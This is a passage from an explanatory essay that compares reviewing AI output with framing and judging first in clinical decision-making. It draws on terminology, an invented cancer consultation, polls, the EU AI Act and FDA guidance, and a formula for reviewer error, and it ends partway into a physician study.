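# Human in the loop and human in front of the loop: AI decision support in healthcare and other critical fields

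## What is the difference between a human in the loop and a human in front of it?

Decision support is software that informs or recommends while a person makes the decision. In a hospital, it may estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, mark a suspicious patch on a scan or rank the drugs that fit a diagnosis, and a doctor decides whether to act on the output. Insurers, child protection offices and airline crews use similar software. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) describes the usual process as a cycle in which information comes in, the AI suggests an action (possibly a wrong one), the person decides with that suggestion in view, and the outcome helps the person judge when to trust the next suggestion.

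In that cycle, the machine's answer comes before the person's. The most common proposal for keeping people in charge of AI accepts this order and has a "human in the loop" check the machine's answer. The alternative is a "human in front of the loop", who says what the decision is for and forms a view of the case before the machine's answer appears. Both arrangements leave the final decision with a person, so they can look identical to an outside observer.

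### In the loop, on the loop, out of it, in command

The "loop" in "human in the loop" was originally a control circuit. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces it to engineering drawings of remotely operated machines, where information runs from the sensors to a controller and instructions run back to the motors. Thomas Sheridan and colleagues extended that circuit to pass through a person who could monitor, operate or reprogram the machine. Aviation researchers had related ideas. In 1991 Charles Billings described "management by consent", under which the automation needs the pilot's involvement, and in 1995 Endsley and Kiris wrote about the poor performance of operators who had fallen "out of the loop" and no longer knew what their system was doing. In machine learning, the phrase came to mean a person who labels training data or corrects the cases that a model gets wrong.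 It is now used more broadly, and *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) applies it to systems from lethal drones to cancer diagnostics.

In decision support, a human in the loop must review, approve or change the machine's proposal before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the machine act by itself and can step in. In a diagram from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), the human is out of the loop when the AI decides and acts without anyone reviewing it. A human in command decides whether, where and under what rules to use the system.

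Official documents differ on the details. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, whose definitions *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces, name three routes to oversight: in the loop, on the loop and in command. "In the loop" means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle, which the guidelines say is often neither possible nor desirable. "On the loop" means that a person can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it once it runs. "In command" includes the choice not to use AI in a given situation. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* defines "on the loop" more narrowly for hospitals: the tool starts an action without prior review, and staff check some of the actions afterwards. It also describes silent deployment, which comes before all of these arrangements. The tool runs on current patients and logs its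 output, but nobody who treats them sees it.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two roles by what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision results, the person is in the loop. If the decision takes effect anyway, the person is on the loop. The two cases are adjacent on a well-known scale of automation by Parasuraman and colleagues (2000). At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto. If a colleague calls a doctor away to another bed before she responds, the level 5 system does not act, but the level 6 system does. Under this test, a person whose signature is compulsory is in the loop, however routine signing has become.

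### In front of the loop

"Human in front of the loop" is a rare phrase with no standard definition. Seven searches for its origin, across the web, preprint servers, the news and the medical index PubMed, found no author who uses it. The searches matched meaning rather than exact words, so they may well have missed a use. *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?* (Saxton, 2026) has the nearest wording. Its diagram shows four possible places for a person, one of them before the loop. The person there shapes the data and the model, which is a developer's job, so the description doesn't fit a doctor seeing a patient.

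A workable definition of a human in front of the loop is a person who sets the aims and limits of the decision and forms a first judgement before seeing the machine's output.

Each part can occur without the other. Doraiswamy and Benioff, in an essay for *Time*, want radiologists to read a brain scan carefully on their own before consulting the AI tool as a second opinion. The radiologist judges first but doesn't set any aims, because what counts as a microbleed is the same for every patient. Baum and Laux describe the reverse case, which they call anticipatory oversight, where a person sets constraints before the system operates and can revise them later. Their example is a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to intervene. Someone can adjust its sensitivity beforehand, which sets its limits without judging any individual emergency.

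Setting aims for a whole service in advance comes close to being in command. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop in this direction to include requirements, design and governance. In medicine, someone has to set the aims for each patient, which a committee can't do in advance, because two patients with the same tumour may want different things from treatment.

The case for judging first rests on independence. Baum and Laux ask whether a person working with a machine could have reached the same judgement without it. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside her own reading of the case could have, but a surgeon who sees the edges of a tumour only through an augmented-reality overlay could not. Clinicians can stay independent in this sense by writing down a view before the output appears, at least for the case at hand, but over years this may not be enough.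 In another of Baum and Laux's examples, an intensive-care clinician has worked with an early-warning system for so long that her own sense of which patients are in danger follows the system's model. That sense would shape her judgement as much before she saw the output as after.

A human in front of the loop is still in the loop by the gate test, since no treatment starts without the doctor's approval. The comparison is therefore between a person who only reviews at the end of the process and one who also frames and judges at the start.

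### Earlier names for nearby ideas

People in medicine were debating this before machine learning arrived. In 1990 Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie, who had both worked on early diagnostic programs, announced the demise of what they called the "Greek Oracle" model, in which the doctor enters the patient's findings and waits for a diagnosis. They objected that the doctor knows the patient far better than the program can, and they wanted the doctor to direct the process and the program to help where the doctor wanted it.

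Other researchers later made a similar complaint by reversing the phrase. Green and Chen wrote in 2019 of "algorithm-in-the-loop" decision making, where the person's decision is the main process and the algorithm is inserted into it. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (Kashima, Oyama and colleagues, 2022) treats that term as another name for decision support. Ben Shneiderman, a specialist in human–computer interaction, preferred to speak of computers in the loop. According to Wilson and colleagues, he reasoned that the loop is peripheral, so computers should go there, with people at the centre.

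Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) developed this reversal most fully in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*. They reserve "human in the loop" for systems where the AI makes the decisions and people correct it, such as a video recommender whose users report bad content. This is narrower than the ordinary sense, in which a doctor who approves an AI's proposal is also in the loop. They argue that many systems called human-in-the-loop are really AI-in-the-loop, because a person runs the process and it would exist without the AI. In their example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury, and the software suggests reconsidering because the patient has diabetes. The physician may answer that the acute pain matters more, or she may change the prescription because she hadn't known about the diabetes.

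In that example, the physician has set the aim and judged first, so it fits a human in front of the loop exactly. But Natarajan and colleagues also list treatment planning as AI-in-the-loop, and there the AI goes first, generating candidate plans from which the physician selects and tailors one. Their label therefore specifies who holds authority but not who goes first.

A pilot in four British planning authorities has the same ambiguity. Malmqvist and Barber (2026), in *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning*, chose an AI-in-the-loop design for software that reads planning applications. The software fills in titles and dates and lists personal details to black out, and an officer confirms or corrects each item. Nothing happens without the officer's approval, so the officer has the authority. But in these two tasks the officer starts from the machine's answer and so is,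 in the ordinary sense, a human in the loop. Only a third function, which looks for features such as a scale bar on a drawing, starts with the officer choosing what to look for.

Authority can also shift between the person and the AI after a system has been labeled. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, expect systems to begin with the person in full control and the AI assisting. Once the software can act on its own, they expect it to make routine decisions and refer risky or unclear ones to people.

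Research on pilots bears more directly on the question of order. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) contrasts support that centres on a recommendation with support that runs alongside the pilot's own decision-making. The second kind can help someone who hasn't decided yet, without giving them the answer.

### One consultation, two designs

In an invented case, an 80-year-old woman with cancer can choose between two treatments. Intensive chemotherapy gives her a better chance of living longer, but it is exhausting and requires many hospital visits. A gentler treatment holds the disease back for less time but disrupts her days much less. The hospital's system ranks treatments by predicted survival. Survival is its proxy objective, the measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. The woman lives alone and wants above all to keep living in her own flat, but no field in her record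 contains that preference.

With the oncologist in the loop, the consultation goes like this.

1. The system takes in the record: age, stage of the cancer, blood results, other illnesses. The oncologist has the same record open. Only the woman knows how much the flat matters to her.
2. The system's answer comes first. It ranks chemotherapy at the top.
3. The oncologist reviews the ranking. She looks for a wrong stage, a kidney value that rules out the dose, a clash with another drug. She finds nothing.
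4. The woman hears that the recommended treatment is chemotherapy. She may bring up the flat at this point, and if she does, it arrives as an objection to a plan that already exists.
5. The oncologist approves the plan or overrides it, which means that she rejects or changes the recommendation. An override alters the answer for this patient. It leaves the aim where the developers put it, and the next patient's ranking will serve survival too.

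With the oncologist in front of the loop, the same people and the same software meet in a different order.

1. The oncologist asks the woman what she hopes for and what she would refuse. A structured way of doing this, before anyone ranks the options, is called preference elicitation. Two people now know about the flat.
2. They turn the answers into aims and limits. Staying in the flat comes before extra months, and a treatment that would probably end in a nursing home is out.
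3. The oncologist writes down a first judgement, the gentler treatment, with her reasons and with what would change her mind.
4. Only now does she open the system's output. If the software accepts aims as an input, it ranks the treatments against hers. If all it can do is predict survival, she reads the prediction as the answer to one of her own questions, namely how much time the gentler treatment is likely to cost. The output may also contain something she missed, such as a problem with the woman's heart medicine.
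5. She takes any disagreement back to the woman, who may find that the difference in time is bigger than she had imagined and choose chemotherapy after all. The aim can change during the appointment, and the patient can change it.

Either treatment can come out of either design. A good oncologist in the first version will ask about the woman's life at step 4 and listen to the reply, and a hurried one in the second will ask at step 1 and write down something useless. The design does fix the question that the doctor starts from. In the first version she starts from "is anything wrong with this plan?", and the honest answer is no, because the plan is a sound way to pursue survival. The flat is not an error in the ranking, so a search for errors won't find it. (How far apart two such treatments can be, in months and in quality of life, is a matter for numbers that come later.)

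| | Human in the loop | Human in front of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Who frames the problem | The developers, through the proxy objective | The clinician and the patient |
| Who judges first | The system | The clinician |
| Who decides | The clinician, with the patient's consent | The same |
| Who can change the aim | The developers, in a later version | The patient, during the consultation |
| How success is measured | Mostly by the accuracy of the recommendations | By whether decisions serve the aims that the patient and clinician set |

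The last row adapts a point from Natarajan and colleagues. When a system drives the decision, developers usually score it on accuracy and similar measures, which they can compute from old records. If a person drives the decision, the evaluation has to cover the person and the software together, using a measure such as health outcomes. An accurate system can still fail this kind of evaluation, which also takes longer and costs more.

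The order of steps also matters because of two habits of mind. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The EU's AI Act requires that human overseers be able to stay aware of this bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the legal wording as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". In the first consultation, the bias would appear at step 3 if the oncologist barely checked the ranking because it is usually right.

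Anchoring is the pull that the first answer, seen or given, has on every later judgement. An oncologist can check the ranking carefully and still be anchored by it, because her thinking starts from chemotherapy and moves away only as far as something pushes it. Anchoring can also happen in the second consultation, where the first answer is the oncologist's own and she may cling to it even when the software has found a real problem with the heart medicine. Having the person answer first guards against anchoring on the software's answer, but accepts the risk that she will anchor on her own. Only experiments that vary the order can show whether this leads to better decisions.

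### The objection to "the loop"

Wilson and colleagues think the "loop" vocabulary does harm, and their argument applies as much to "in front of the loop" as to "in the loop". In engineering, a control loop is a path that returns to its origin. Decision systems have no such path, because the information about a patient comes from many places and nobody expects the decision to flow back to each of them. The metaphor also blends two meanings. Someone whose colleagues keep her in the loop receives information and normally need not act on it, while someone in a control loop is there to act. A seller who promises "a human in the loop" can therefore let customers imagine a person who acts while supplying one who only receives information.

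They call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, which makes a product sound better for the environment than it is. They add that EU data protection law somewhat encourages it, because certain rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and a nominal human may be enough to take a system outside those rules. Saxton similarly suspects that the recent surge in the phrase "human in the loop" does "emotional work rather than descriptive work". Wilson and colleagues don't think Shneiderman's reversal solves the problem, because putting the computers in the loop still implies that a loop exists and still reduces the many ways people and machines combine to movement along a single line. They make an exception for systems that keep learning from their users' corrections, which do contain a loop, but one designed to improve the model rather than to provide oversight.

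Wilson and colleagues are largely right about the phrase "a human in the loop". It doesn't specify whether the oncologist saw the ranking before she met the patient, or whether she could influence its aim. But the questions they want designers to ask instead are also about position. Designers would ask whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the person's contribution, and whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or waits for an instruction. Baum and Laux also say that the spatial metaphor hides more than it shows, so they define the positions more strictly, by what happens when the person does nothing.

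A strict position guarantees very little by itself. Baum and Laux point out that someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without thinking, is in the loop by their definition but oversees nothing. The same could happen in front of the loop if the doctor types a first judgement in ten seconds just to make the ranking appear. Even so, an outsider with access to the software can check the sequence, for example whether the ranking stays hidden until the clinician has recorded the patient's aims, a treatment and a reason. That is true of only one of the consultations above, whereas "Clinicians review all recommendations" would be true of both.

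## Why do high-stakes fields want a person to decide?

In both versions of the cancer consultation, the oncologist makes the final decision, although the software could have picked a treatment and booked the first session by itself. Hospitals, insurers and child protection offices keep a person in that position for several reasons. This section considers them separately because a reason may justify having a person review the machine's answer without justifying having a person lead.

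### Harm that nobody can undo

A surgeon who removes a healthy kidney can't put it back, and a court that takes a child from her parents because of a false alarm can't give her those years back. In their 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, UNESCO's member states took the common view that a human should make the final decision when it is irreversible or hard to reverse, or may be a matter of life and death.

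Irreversibility alone doesn't justify having a person decide, though. It makes a mistake more serious no matter who makes it, so it favours whichever decider makes fewer mistakes. Adding a person helps only if she catches more of the machine's errors than she introduces herself. A compulsory pause may also have some value, since it gives new information time to arrive. Crootof and colleagues include "friction" among nine roles that a human in the loop might play.

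This argument supports a reviewer who can stop the treatment. It doesn't require the reviewer to judge the case first, although a second opinion that just copies the first isn't much of a safeguard.

The harm from delay can be irreversible too. A patient with sepsis may die while an alert waits for approval, so the risk of irreversible harm can also be a reason not to require a human decision. People can still set limits beforehand, as someone does with the sensitivity of a car's emergency brake. Crootof and colleagues take no position on whether machines should ever make irreversible decisions, partly because the three of them generally can't agree, as they acknowledge in a footnote, and partly because the answer depends on context.

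### Facts that never reach the machine

People may know relevant facts that a prediction from the record alone will miss. No database included the 80-year-old woman's wish to stay in her flat. Similarly, a doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking her tablets, and a social worker at the door may learn that a grandmother has moved in to help.

The psychologist Paul Meehl described this problem in 1954. A formula may predict very reliably that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. However, people who are free to override a formula tend to find such exceptions too often. Private knowledge improves a decision only when it is both true and relevant, and a clinician's hunch can feel like knowledge even when it is neither true nor relevant.

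A reviewer can add a missing fact she already knows, but she won't discover what the record lacks by checking the output against it. Someone has to talk to the patient, and only the human-first design makes that a fixed step. Missing facts are therefore a moderately good reason to have a person lead, though the reason gets weaker as software takes in more of what happens in the consulting room.

### Choices that turn on values

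More data wouldn't remove the need to choose between a longer life and an easier one. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) separates four questions that a responsible medical decision has to answer: what is true, what ought to be done, who the patient is as a person, and what the evidence means in these circumstances. It argues that technical performance can't settle these questions and that a good answer to one doesn't answer the others. For instance, an excellent survival model can help establish what is true, but not whether survival should come first. The paper is conceptual and presents the use of these four questions in software design as a hypothesis for others to test.

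The strongest reason to put a person in front of the loop is that some decisions depend on values. As in the cancer consultation, a reviewer can check an AI system's ranking thoroughly without ever asking whether the options were ranked by the right goal.

The values behind a medical decision should be the patient's. A doctor who applies her own preference for aggressive treatment has done no better than the software, so having a human decide isn't enough unless someone has asked the patient what they want. Software can also take preferences as an input. If it does so well, a person still has to elicit those preferences and check that the program represents them correctly, but she doesn't have to rank the options herself.

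Some decisions involve less value judgment than others. Whether a scan shows a bleed is a question of fact. The threshold at which software flags a suspicious shadow is partly a value choice, because lowering it means fewer missed bleeds but more false alarms. However, a department can set that threshold once for everyone.

### Someone who answers for the result

After a bad outcome, the patient or her family wants someone who can explain the decision and pay compensation if it was careless. Nobody can sue software or strike it off the medical register. In a malpractice case, the court asks whether the clinician met the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent colleague would have done. Since decision support only advises, the decision counts as the clinician's, and she is an obvious person to sue even when the advice was wrong.

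Hospitals and manufacturers may share the doctor's liability. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) describes legal frameworks that lag behind the adoption of AI and leave all three parties exposed, and says the standard of care may come to include AI. Tambone and colleagues use the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which a validated tool is so established and accessible that others can reasonably expect a professional to consider it. Past that point, a doctor could face a claim for either following a wrong recommendation or ignoring a right one.

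*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes human operators who take the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest person.

Her main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The plant shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes were useless because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed it. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator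 and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water, so they switched off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but she objects to blaming them alone, because that leaves out the designers of the control room and the managers who had cut corners on valve tests and let the clogged pipe cause trouble for weeks. A doctor who sees a risk score without the data behind it can be in a similar position, formally in charge but badly informed. Elish draws on a few famous accidents, none of them medical, and their press coverage, so her work shows that blame can fall this way but not how often it does.

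Lawmakers can create such positions without meaning to. Crootof and colleagues cite Ben Green's count of more than forty government policies that require human oversight of, or involvement in, algorithmic decisions. They think policymakers often fall into what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers in this trap see that an algorithm is bad at something people are good at, so they add a person. The combination has its own problems, such as a reviewer who trusts the machine too much, and the law rarely accounts for them.

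They want lawmakers to specify what the person is for. The roles they list include correcting errors, justifying the decision, protecting the dignity of the people affected and bearing responsibility. These roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must have time, information and the authority to change the outcome, but someone who only bears responsibility need only be named. A law that requires a human without specifying the role can therefore be satisfied by someone who is unable to correct errors.

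Price's *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025) argues that regulators and hospitals can check some things centrally but leave much of the governance of medical AI to "the individual provider in the room", who presumably knows the patient and can make sure that the AI works safely for her. Price thinks the evidence shows that clinicians are poorly prepared for this. In an interview with Michigan Law, he attributed the problem to lack of time, automation bias, and older doctors' lack of training. HealthDay's *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (2026) supports the point about training. Of 1,007 clinicians, 89% had used AI at work in the past year, but only 20% had received any formal training in it.

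Price also objects that the expert often isn't there. A tool that does an ophthalmologist's work could help a town that has no ophthalmologist, but not if one must confirm every answer. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises his advice to policymakers as reducing the clinician's role in oversight. Price still expects clinicians to be in the loop in many settings for a long time. He wants hospitals to tell them what their role is, to monitor how clinician and software perform together, and to accept that some uses will have no human in the loop.

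That advice is awkward for both designs. A first judgement takes more of a clinician's time than a review does, so the human-first order is even harder to provide in the town without an ophthalmologist. Where a clinician is present, leading the decision at least gives her more of the control that people assume she had when they blame her. It also produces a dated record of what she thought before she saw the output. The record could protect her if it shows careful reasoning, or help the other side's lawyer if she abandoned a correct first view. Accountability requires only that someone be answerable, which could be a hospital or a manufacturer, so it is a weak reason for either design unless the person also has real control.

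### Consent and trust

Patients may want a doctor to decide even if the doctor doesn't improve the decision. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) has the most detailed recent figures. Pew surveyed 3,488 US adults between June 22 and 28, 2026, and asked about eight tasks. The answers, in percent, were as follows.

| Task | Not open | Open with a final human review | Open to AI alone |
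|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 12 | 52 | 26 |
| Appointment scheduling | 18 | 44 | 29 |
| Prescription refills | 21 | 53 | 17 |
| Note-taking in the consultation | 23 | 56 | 13 |
| Analysis of scans | 26 | 60 | 6 |
| Explanation of lab results | 31 | 53 | 8 |
| Diagnosis | 41 | 47 | 3 |
| Insurance claim decisions | 46 | 38 | 5 |

Acceptance of AI falls as the task moves from administration toward decisions about the patient. 73% of respondents would let AI schedule appointments, alone or with review, and 50% would let it make a diagnosis. Insurance claims are the only task for which the most common answer is to refuse AI outright, and some US states have begun to regulate how insurers use AI in denying claims.

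Heath (2026) wrote in *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools*, a news report on the survey, that respondents weren't comfortable with AI for diagnosis or claims even with a human in the loop. The table roughly supports this for claims, but more people accepted AI for diagnosis with a final review than rejected it. Heath's reading fits better with a separate question, in which 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, and 30% said they would be comfortable. People evidently find it easier to be open to AI in general than to be comfortable with it in their own care. In a breakdown by Pew Research Center (2026), 43% of people with upper incomes were comfortable, compared with 22% of those with lower incomes. Adults under 30 were the age group most likely to be uncomfortable, at 68%.

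Familiarity with AI hasn't clearly reassured people. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to worsen patients' health rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026, while people over 65 became more hopeful. SSRS's *Among those who use AI, half of Americans rely on AI* describes a smaller poll of 1,007 adults for Ohio State University's medical center, in which 42% were open to AI in their care in January 2026, down from 52% in 2024.

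"A human does a final review" describes a human in the loop, and Pew Research Center offered no option in which the doctor judges first. A poll of 5,330 adults by West Health and Gallup, which HealthDay reported in November 2026, comes closer to comparing the two arrangements. For medical images, 53% were comfortable with AI making the decision if a doctor could override it, and 52% with a doctor deciding with some help from AI. For prescriptions, the figures were 49% and 45%. With no doctor involved, comfort dropped to 13% for images and 11% for prescriptions. Respondents cared a great deal about whether a doctor was involved, but hardly at all about whether the doctor or the AI led. The questions didn't explain the risks of either arrangement, so people who knew about automation bias might answer differently.

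A more basic problem for consent is that many patients don't know when AI is in use. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 81% want a provider to tell them if AI helps to make a diagnosis, and 56% want to know even when it only schedules appointments. Only 16% said a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% weren't sure. Most (63%) wanted more say over its use.

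A reviewer doesn't meet these wishes, and neither does a doctor who leads but never mentions the software. Disclosure would meet the first wish, but it may not be enough for someone who is frightened or very ill. *The Duty to Care*, a forthcoming law article previewed on Bar-Ilan University's website, criticises rules that treat the patient as an independent holder of rights who needs a notice and "a human somewhere in the process". Patients often depend on professional judgement because they are in no state to exercise their own. Trust is therefore a reason to have a doctor take responsibility for the patient's care as a whole, which is closer to leading than to checking outputs. But this argument concerns what doctors owe their patients, and the polls don't show patients asking for that particular design.

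### What the EU's AI Act requires

Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, expect most clinical AI tools, including imaging tools, decision support and triage software, to count as high-risk under the Act. For high-risk tools, two articles of the Act govern the human role, one for the companies that provide the system and one for the hospitals that use it.

Article 14 is about design. Under its first paragraph, providers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The second gives the purpose, which is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The third ties the amount of oversight to the risk, the context and how autonomous the system is, and lets the provider either build the measures into the product or specify them for the hospital to carry out. The fourth lists what the overseer must be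 in a position to do, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The fifth paragraph applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

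Only that last paragraph requires a person to confirm the system's output before anyone acts on it. A medical system could satisfy the rest of Article 14 while acting by itself, as long as a competent person watches it and can step in, so the article is compatible with a human on the loop as well as a human in it. Most of the abilities on the list are those of a reviewer, since they concern a system that is already running or an output that already exists. The article does not require the overseer to form her own view beforehand, and the provider defines the system's intended purpose.

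Article 26 sets out the hospital's duties. The hospital must use the system according to the instructions (paragraph 1) and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support (paragraph 2). It may organise its own resources as it chooses when carrying out the provider's oversight measures (paragraph 3). Any input data it controls must be relevant and representative (paragraph 4). It must monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, report serious incidents (paragraph 5) and keep the logs (paragraph 6). Other paragraphs cover informing staff, registration by public bodies, data protection, police use of biometrics and cooperation with the authorities. Paragraph 11 requires users of certain listed systems, including those for emergency triage, to tell people that AI is helping to make decisions about them.

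Paragraph 2 addresses part of Price's complaint, because it makes the hospital responsible for giving reviewers what they need. Dennstädt and colleagues infer from it that hospitals have a practical duty to train staff, and cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. Paragraph 3 matters more for the choice between the two designs, because it would probably let a hospital hide the output until the doctor had recorded a first judgement, as long as this didn't conflict with the provider's instructions. The Act therefore permits a human in front of the loop but doesn't require one.

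None of this binds hospitals yet. Dennstädt and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the high-risk duties would start in August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, which the National Law Review published in July 2026, an EU amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed these duties. They now start on December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists individually, such as emergency triage, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

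### The American test of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software from the legal definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria. It can't analyze medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work with other kinds of medical information, and it must support health professionals or make recommendations to them. One of its purposes must also be to let the professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it when diagnosing or treating a patient.

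The fourth criterion describes a human in the loop, because the doctor examines the grounds for a recommendation that already exists. The criterion doesn't require her to have a view of her own, although the word "independently" might suggest that it does. It also concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, so a doctor who never opens the explanation doesn't affect the exemption.

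The FDA revised its guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29. The four criteria are set by statute and did not change. One change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 version, a program had to offer a list of options to qualify, so developers had to invent alternatives even when only one option made sense. The agency still reads the law that way, but it now says it won't enforce the device rules against a program that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency never defines "clinically appropriate". The change slightly reduces the doctor's role, because she accepts or refuses one recommendation instead of choosing from a list.

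The 2022 guidance excluded software for time-critical decisions under the third criterion, but the new guidance considers urgency under the fourth. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a town hall for industry, officials explained that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user has too little time to consider other information. They distinguished between following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. In their examples, a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble can fall outside device regulation, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The agency also now advises developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader.

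Two of the town hall's examples come closer to putting a human in front of the loop, apparently by accident. One program drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment and takes the patient's preferences as an input, so someone must have asked for them. The other summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis. It would be a device if it analysed the scan itself, so the exempt version works only after the radiologist has looked at the scan and recorded what she saw. The agency drew that line because of the kind of data, and nobody at the town hall presented it as a way to protect her judgement.

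Developers have a commercial reason to design products that qualify for the exemption. Price (2026), in *An Incidental Standard for Medical AI*, argues that the guidance has become a quasi-standard for how clinicians and AI should interact, although its purpose is only to define what the FDA doesn't regulate. Covington notes that the guidance doesn't specifically address AI, including chatbots for clinicians, and that the FDA hasn't defined which decisions count as time-critical.

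### WHO and UNESCO

The two UN agencies with general positions on the subject have set out non-binding principles. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, begins with the protection of autonomy, which means that people should remain in control of healthcare systems and medical decisions. It also proposes a "human warranty", under which patients and clinicians help to evaluate a system during its development and use, with human supervision upstream and downstream of the algorithm. The downstream supervision is ordinary review, while the upstream supervision resembles a human in front of the loop. But the upstream supervision works at the level of the system, so patients as a group may influence what the software is for, while the woman who wants to keep her flat still gets no say in her own ranking.

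UNESCO's recommendation allows people to hand over control to AI in limited contexts, as long as the choice to do so remains theirs, which keeps a human in command. It is stricter about diagnosis and treatment, where AI may assist but humans must always make the final decision. That wording leaves open what they do before deciding, so an oncologist who approves the software's ranking without first thinking about the case complies as fully as one who asked the patient first.

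## Does a clinician who reviews AI output catch its mistakes?

Clinicians who review AI output catch some of its mistakes, but they also replace some of its right answers with wrong ones. The EU's AI Act requires that an overseer be able to override the output, but this helps patients only if the overseer can tell which outputs to override. In most experiments, doctors could sometimes tell, but often not well enough to outperform the AI alone.

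### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *o* of its right answers. The errors that remain are the ones she missed plus the ones she introduced:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

If an AI is wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases, it makes 100 errors. A reviewer who checks every case and corrects 40% of those errors leaves 60. If she also overturns 5% of the AI's 900 correct answers, she adds 45 errors, for a total of 105, five more than the AI would have made alone.

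Now suppose a better AI is wrong in only 2% of cases. The same reviewer corrects 8 of its 20 errors and leaves 12, but she overturns 49 of its 980 right answers. The total is 61, about three times as many as the AI makes alone. With a much worse AI, the same person would be very useful:

| AI's error rate | Errors by the AI alone | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors she introduces | Total after review |
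|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 180 | 35 | 215 |
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| 2% | 20 | 12 | 49 | 61 |

Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*o*. For this reviewer, that means the AI must err in more than about one case in nine. If the AI errs in 2% of cases and she still catches 40% of its errors, her review reduces errors only if she overturns fewer than about one in 120 of its right answers.

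The example assumes only two possible answers, so every catch leads to the right one. A doctor may rightly reject the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia but choose another wrong one, so *c* should include only the errors that she replaces with the right answer. The example also keeps *c* and *o* fixed while the AI improves. People may check a reliable AI less carefully, which would lower *c*, but they may also overrule it less often, which would lower *o*.

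The formula also gives every error the same weight. A reviewer who prevents 40 fatal mistakes and introduces 45 trivial ones has done a good job, even though the total number of errors rises by five. The formula also requires a right answer to compare each decision with. If the measure is survival, ranking chemotherapy first counts as correct even for the woman who wants to stay in her flat.

### An experiment that fits the formula

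Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA and could change their own. CORA is a system in which a language model searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 physicians improving and only one getting worse.

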